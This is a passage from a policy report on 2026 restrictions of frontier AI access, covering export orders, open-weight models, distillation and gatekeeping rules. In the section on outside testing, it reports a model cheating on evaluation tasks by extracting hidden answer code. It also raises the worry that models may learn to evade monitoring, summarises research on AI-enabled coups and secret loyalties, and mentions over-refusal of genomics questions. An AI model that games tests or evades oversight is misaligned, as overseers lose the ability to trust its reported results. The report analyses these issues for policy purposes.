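A country can also seek a promise that its access will continue. Microsoft has publicly pledged to its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. But a lawsuit might not restore service quickly. Anthropic had to obey the June order the same evening, and its models were available again before a court had ruled on the one known challenge to the order.

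An agreement with the US government would address the source of the risk more directly. Britain's October arrangement is the closest example, but it covers early testing by one institute and might not protect ordinary British customers from an export order. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

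A stronger guarantee would define an emergency, require notice and let essential users, such as hospitals, keep using the model while officials investigated. The United States might refuse because it would want to be able to act within hours against a dangerous model. A compromise could protect access to older models. That would barely have constrained the United States in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available anyway.

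### Using open-weight models

Open-weight models protect best against a cutoff. A country that has already downloaded the weights and has the computers to run them can keep using the models whatever the developer or its government decides. The main drawbacks are the expense of running them and a delay in getting the newest abilities.

Andrew Strait, a senior official at the British institute, estimated in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The effect of such a delay depends on the work. A ministry that translates documents would hardly notice it, but a bank might find flaws in its software six months after attackers with a stronger model did, which could eliminate the whole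 head start that Anthropic expected Mythos to give defenders.

Many of the best open models are Chinese. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. RUSI argues that further American restrictions would push more countries towards Chinese models and give China influence.

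Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models either. A country that runs the weights on its own computers does not need to send its data to China, but the model may still have political biases or security weaknesses from its training. The country can test for these and train the model further. However, it can't count on the next version being open, because the developer can decide to keep it closed or the Chinese government can require that.

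### Chips for China

American policy towards China targets the supply of chips as well as access to models. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and more to serve it to customers. A shortage limits how many experiments a company can run and how many people can use its model, though it doesn't make training impossible.

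The Trump administration loosened the controls in January 2026, when the department began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Exporters had to show, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained under the stricter policy. Chinese developers can also rent powerful chips in data centres outside China. That same January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to let officials close this gap.

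No comparable export order applies to ordinary use of American models, because Lutnick lifted the June controls. The models' developers still ban customers in China, but those customers can get access through resellers. The bans therefore probably do more to keep out businesses that follow the rules than to keep out Chinese developers determined to study a model.

### The dispute over distillation

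On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation here means training one model on another model's answers.

Suppose a company collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, that would cost $1 million. If the company spread the requests over 5,000 accounts, each account would make only 2,000 requests and might look like an ordinary busy customer. The company would still have to build a capable model to train on the answers, but it would avoid much of the work of learning what good answers look like.

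Distillation is common, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build competing products. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July, two months before the public accusation.

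The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American claim, if true, strengthens the case for closer checks on customers. It also implies that Chinese developers will find it hard to overtake American models just by copying their answers.

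### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after Fable 5 came out. The Next Web reported that K3 had equalled the best public American models on at least one benchmark. If the restrictions were meant to stop Chinese developers from building models near the frontier, K3 is strong evidence that they failed.

It is weaker evidence that the gap had disappeared. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro had already shown that a single benchmark can be misleading. Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a Chinese model that matched it in July would still have been more than three months behind.

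It is impossible to tell from K3 whether the restrictions slowed Moonshot down, because nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited chips. The distillation allegation adds to the uncertainty. If Moonshot relied heavily on answers from American models, K3's performance depended partly on access that the restrictions failed to block, and better enforcement might widen the gap between Chinese and American models. If it did not, Chinese developers can come close to the frontier with their own methods and the chips they have, and restricting access to American models would hold them back much less.

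The chip controls might also limit how many customers a developer can serve or delay its next model. Benchmarks wouldn't show these effects, because they only measure how well a model answers a fixed set of questions. A company with few chips could produce one excellent model and still struggle to sell it widely. A developer's limited capacity to serve customers matters less when it publishes the model's weights, because users abroad can then run the model on their own chips.

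### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A testing institute could cite the first promise when asking for a model, but a company could still refuse on the grounds that testing is not appropriate. Neither promise would keep a foreign customer's service running during an American export order, and the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

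Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal does not address a right to use the strongest models, but independent overseers would need some access to models to check them. For most frontier models, that would require American companies to cooperate. In September, Trump had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

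## Who gains and who loses when access is restricted?

In 2026, developers' own staff and selected companies got access to the strongest models first. Foreign customers had to wait, and small American organisations, start-ups and researchers often did too.

### How long each group waited

The table counts from the day each model reached its first outside customers. "Without it" means the days a group was without access because of the June export order.

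| Group | Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Mythos 5, from 9 June | Fable 5, from 9 June | GPT-5.6, from 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 42 days earlier | Earlier, date unknown; foreign staff then 14 days without it | Earlier, date unknown | Earlier, date unknown |
| Government testers | Unknown | Earlier, date unknown | Earlier, date unknown | Unknown |
| Selected US organisations | 0 days | 0 days, then 14 days without it | 0 days, then 19 days without it | 0 days |
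| American public | 63 days, for Fable 5 | No public release | 0 days, then 19 days without it | 13 days |
| Foreign users | At most 56 days for selected organisations; 63 days for the public, for Fable 5 | Selected partners only; return date unknown | 0 days, then 19 days without it | 11 days for a wider preview; 13 days for the public |
| Users of open weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

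The public waited 63 days after Mythos Preview, from 7 April to 9 June. For GPT-5.6, the wait was 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. Some foreign customers got access to GPT-5.6 two days before the public, because OpenAI was "expanding preview access globally" on 7 July, as 9to5Mac reported.

Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the first partners got access on 7 April and 105 days before the public could use a model of this class. In the 85 days from 7 April to 1 July, the public had access to such a model for only three.

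Most of the unknown dates concern staff and testers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) mentions an internal testing period but gives no dates. During that period, the company's average active researcher generated more than twice as many tokens a day as at the peak of GPT-5.5's use. OpenAI's research thus benefited from the model before any customer had it, but how long OpenAI had this early access is not public.

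There are only forecasts of when open-weight models will catch up. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind. Counting from 7 April, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between 7 October 2026 and 7 January 2027. It is not clear that one had arrived by early December.

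Delays also cost the developers money. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 90 days, GPT-5.6 lost 14% of it and Fable 5 lost 21%. The financial loss was probably smaller, since customers could keep paying for older models. Ball had a personal interest in the question, because he was joining OpenAI around that time (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

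### Large companies

The companies with access to Mythos Preview had their biggest advantage before Fable 5 came out. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says security start-ups, systems integrators and allied governments all checked the partner list and found only a small selection of American corporations. Partners could use the model only for defensive work, which kept them from using its general abilities freely against competitors but not from winning security customers.

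The disadvantage for everyone else shrank in June, when Anthropic released the model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Test scores published by OpenAI give a rough measure of the gap. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary programming, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Fable 5 passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as that model on them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A company without approval to use Mythos 5 therefore lost almost nothing in everyday programming, but its model scored only about half as well at building exploits.

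Outsiders also benefit when a large company uses a restricted model to fix its software. Firefox users got Mozilla's 271 repairs without using Mythos, and a bank's customers are safer if the bank finds the flaws in its software before a thief does. The benefits of exclusive access are therefore shared more widely with a defensive tool than with, say, a model that predicts share prices, which mostly benefits whoever has it.

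### Small hospitals, banks and utilities

Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, but does little about their shortage of staff. According to the Federal Register, officials must look for grant money for applicants that develop AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. They must also expand a federal programme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. Neither measure directly pays for a technician at a rural hospital. The Stimson Center notes that the administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

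There is little public evidence on how many small operators could use a model like Mythos. The number depends partly on how many of them control their own software.

A rural hospital with one technician might buy its patient-record system from a software company and be unable to change the code. If the technician got access to Mythos and it found 40 flaws in the system, she could report them, block some network connections and wait for a patch. The hospital would gain more if the software company had the model, because the company could fix the flaws and send one tested update to all its customers. The technician would still have to install the update without interrupting doctors and nurses.

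So the hospital may depend more on its supplier's access than on its own. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose software runs in 30 hospitals, each serving 20,000 people, protects only 600,000. It would have looked unimportant by that measure, even though those hospitals might have no alternative to its software. Such a company has been able to apply through Anthropic's verification programme since 6 October, 182 days after the first partners got a Mythos model.

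Direct access matters more for a water utility that has assembled its own control network. Its supplier cannot see, for example, that an engineer connected a pump to the public internet and forgot about it. The utility could hire a security firm to use the model to look for such mistakes, if it can pay for the inspection and the repairs.

### Start-ups and open-source developers

*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House mostly left out smaller and open-source developers when it went through its voluntary framework with companies in August. The coalition that wanted the framework published argues that secrecy favours the largest companies. A developer that has been told the rules can schedule its tests, prepare the secure storage officials expect and promise customers a realistic launch date, while a newcomer has to guess and may discover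 a requirement only after announcing a launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also commented on a draft, which gave them a chance to steer the rules towards their existing practices.

This argument currently applies to only a few companies, since a typical start-up does not develop models advanced enough for the framework to cover. The advantage would matter much more to a well-funded newcomer about to catch up with the leading developers, since it could lose its first large customers if it were delayed by a few weeks.

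Restricted access affects many more start-ups as customers. If a start-up sells a programming tool and a competitor gets a better model 13 days earlier, the competitor can adapt its product and advertise the improvement first. But a company's size does not determine whether it gets early access. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.6 included early results from the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. Lovable reported that the model needed about 25% fewer steps than its predecessor to build an app. OpenAI did not disclose whether either company was among the 20 preview partners, but some young companies clearly had the model before their competitors.

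Developers also restrict potential competitors directly. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to build competing models, and Fable 5 has a classifier that looks for requests about building frontier models, such as designing the software that trains them across thousands of chips. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers that may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. It expects the classifier not to affect the vast majority of AI research. The policy has a plausible safety purpose, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

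The launch version of Fable 5 was worse for researchers because they could not always tell when they were getting a weaker answer. According to the Stimson Center, the model notified users of every downgrade except those meant to prevent distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source work and misleading users. The company apologised and made the downgrades visible on 11 June. A hidden downgrade can do more damage than a refusal because a researcher may unknowingly publish a result from a different model.

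### Independent and academic researchers

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, had unusually good access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw reasoning the model produces before it answers. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June, the day the first 20 customers got the model, so METR must have started testing before then.

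The findings show why outside testing is useful. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. How METR treated the cheating changed the result enormously:

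| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | About 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. A customer who saw only one of them might badly overestimate or underestimate the model.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says this review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. It still supports such experiments because a more formal arrangement would take longer to set up.

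Testers cannot answer some questions even with this access. METR took OpenAI's reports of the model's misbehaviour as a good sign, because they showed that the company's monitoring could catch it. If a later model seems much better behaved, it may be safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell the difference, and testers rarely get that before a release.

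Most university researchers have much less access and must work with the public version. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a chart comparing models on genomics because the model refused most of the questions. A filter meant to stop someone from making a weapon can also block a plant scientist studying a crop disease. An academic whose project does not fit Anthropic's programme for vetted biologists has to use an older model or a competitor's.

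Restrictions also make results harder to check. A professor who doubts METR's figures for GPT-5.6 cannot repeat the tests on the version without safeguards unless OpenAI agrees. She could study an open-weight model in much greater depth, including its weights, but it might not show behaviour that appears only in the strongest models.

### Who gains power from restricted access?

In late June Ball argued that restricting access to frontier AI makes bad futures more likely and is incompatible with a democratic republic, according to a summary by Mowshowitz. This conclusion holds only if frontier AI is a major source of economic and political power, citizens need a share of that power to govern themselves, and the officials and companies that choose the users are unable or unwilling to share it fairly. Ball also argues that the only way to learn how to use the models safely is to release them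 widely, with cautious safeguards at first, and then adjust.

Mowshowitz accepts most of Ball's criticism of the administration but considers some restriction at the very frontier inevitable and necessary. He argues that defenders need a head start to patch their software. This assumes that they use the time well and that developers can keep the model from attackers in the meantime.

The disagreement depends largely on how long a restriction lasts and which abilities it covers. A 13-day delay before everyone gets the same model does little to weaken citizens. A permanent system that gave officials and favoured companies a better general-purpose model would be far more serious, because journalists, opposition parties and small businesses would keep falling behind. The arrangement for Mythos 5 lies between these cases. The public lacks some of the model's abilities indefinitely, but those are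 mainly in hacking and biology. Democracies already keep citizens from owning many weapons, so Ball's claim is too strong if it covers every restriction. It is much more convincing for the abilities people use to write, plan and understand what their government is doing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the think tank Forethought, examines a more extreme danger, that AI could help a small group seize power. It points out that anyone who seizes or holds power by force has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing helpers. The paper names exclusive access as one of three main risks, along with AI systems that are openly loyal to particular leaders and systems with secret loyalties. With exclusive access, a few people inside a company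 or government could use an unreleased system to plan, hack or design weapons while nobody else had a comparable system to detect or resist them.

Exclusive access could enable a coup only if the AI could replace the people a coup requires, the group's lead was large, and colleagues or safeguards inside the organisation failed to stop the group. The models of June 2026 did not appear to meet the first condition. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's lead was also short, since OpenAI had a competing model within weeks. But this is weak evidence about later models. The staff's head start would also become more dangerous if AI progress sped up, because a model 42 days ahead could then be much more capable than anything outside the company.

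The Stimson Center worries that a few companies and agencies will gradually come to decide who may use AI and which questions it will answer. It argues that restrictions work only briefly, because open models will soon have the same abilities, and that they draw money and attention away from fixing software. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

The two halves of the Stimson Center's argument are in tension. If open models catch up in six to nine months, exclusive access to any one model lasts no longer than that, which limits the power it can bring. The concentration of power would last only if the selected users kept getting newer restricted models, or if they used the first one to gain something that others' later access could not undo, such as control of a market.

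A government can also gain power by taking models away. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes the June shutdown as a new instrument of state power, because officials could switch off a widely used system without publicly giving their reasons. This power depends on people relying on a few hosted models. The order could not cut off access to the open-weight models that Moonshot and Z.ai released that month, though those were not necessarily as capable as Mythos.

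The opposite worry is that wide access would help many attackers. Anthropic says that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks". This worry assumes that a lack of expertise has held many attackers back, that a model can supply that expertise, that some users will get past the safeguards, and that defenders cannot fix vulnerabilities in time.

An exercise with Mythos 5 offers some evidence that a model can supply scarce expertise. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant diseases, with people skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, and the work was defensive and done on paper. But a model that helps a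 general biologist match a specialist could also help someone plan an attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) argues for wide access. GPT-5.6 had been better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so the company expected wide access to help defenders more than attackers, at least until models got better at attacking.

Both worries can be partly right, because they concern different abilities. A developer can restrict help with exploits and dangerous pathogens while letting everyone use the rest of the model. That reduces the danger from attackers without leaving the public far behind. But someone still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous and who may use them, and whoever decides gains power over everyone who applies.

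### Rules for fairer gatekeeping

Published criteria would do most to reduce favouritism and the disadvantage start-ups face. A newcomer could prepare for a review without attending private meetings, and a rejected company could compare itself with those that were accepted. After its own models became available again, Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" with the same rules for every frontier developer. A published rule could still be unfair, however. If access went only to companies whose failure would affect 100 million people, a small hospital supplier would know why it was excluded but would still have no access.

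A time limit would prevent a temporary restriction from quietly becoming permanent. A 30-day limit would not have affected GPT-5.6 or Fable 5, whose restrictions ended after 13 and 19 days. It would matter for Mythos 5, which has no public release date. But releasing a powerful hacking tool to everyone because a deadline had passed would be reckless. A safer rule would end the restriction at the deadline unless officials or the developer published fresh reasons for keeping it. This would protect the public against neglect and delay, but not against officials or a developer willing to renew the restriction on weak grounds.

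An appeal would help people and companies that a gatekeeper had rejected by mistake or out of hostility. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Ordinary courts may be too slow. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls seven days later, before any ruling. A panel that had to decide within a few days could provide a remedy while it was still useful. For appeals to work, officials would also have to tell a company when they remove it from a partner list, because a company that doesn't know it was removed can't appeal.

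Ball's proposal for independent review resembles Fathom's plan for licensed private auditors, with elected institutions deciding how safe a model must be. Officials would find it harder to present a political decision as a technical one. If the reviewers could also examine models that a company used internally, they might notice staff misusing a system unavailable to outsiders. But newcomers might be no better off if the reviewers relied on the largest developers for income.

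Guaranteed access for researchers would make the public less dependent on companies' own claims. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers and evaluators adopt common names for levels of access, from black-box access, in which a tester sees only the answers, to white-box access, in which the tester can examine the model's inner workings. It also recommends that access be secure and limited in time, and warns against letting security concerns block important tests. METR's experience suggests that researchers also need a right to publish their conclusions about safety, with the developer allowed to remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Guaranteed access could not cover everyone who asked, because each additional tester with a version that lacks safeguards increases the risk of a leak.

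These rules would do little for the hospital with one technician. The technician might get access sooner and understand why she had waited, but she would have no more time to install patches. The Stimson Center's proposal to spend more on patching and making computer systems more resilient would help her more. The money could pay for the supplier to test its updates or for several hospitals to share a security team, and both would still be useful after the restricted model became available to everyone.
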